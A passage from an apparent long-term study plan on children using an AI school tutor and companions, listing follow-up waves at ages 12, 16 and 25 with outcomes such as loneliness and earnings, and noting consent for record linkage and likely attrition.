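| 12 | 2031, before the other districts start | Mathematics, and writing without AI | The same survey, plus how children settle arguments |
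| 16 | 2035 | Exam results and choice of courses | Loneliness (the main outcome for companions), close friendships, depression and anxiety |
| 25 | 2044 | Qualifications and earnings | Relationships and use of mental health care |

The comparison at age 12 is the last one with children who have never had the school's tutor. After that, the study measures the effect of starting the tutor four years earlier. Researchers should ask families in 2027 for permission to link the children's data to their later education, tax and health records, and ask the children themselves when they turn 18. By 2044 many of the children will have moved, and those who are doing badly may be the least likely to answer a survey.
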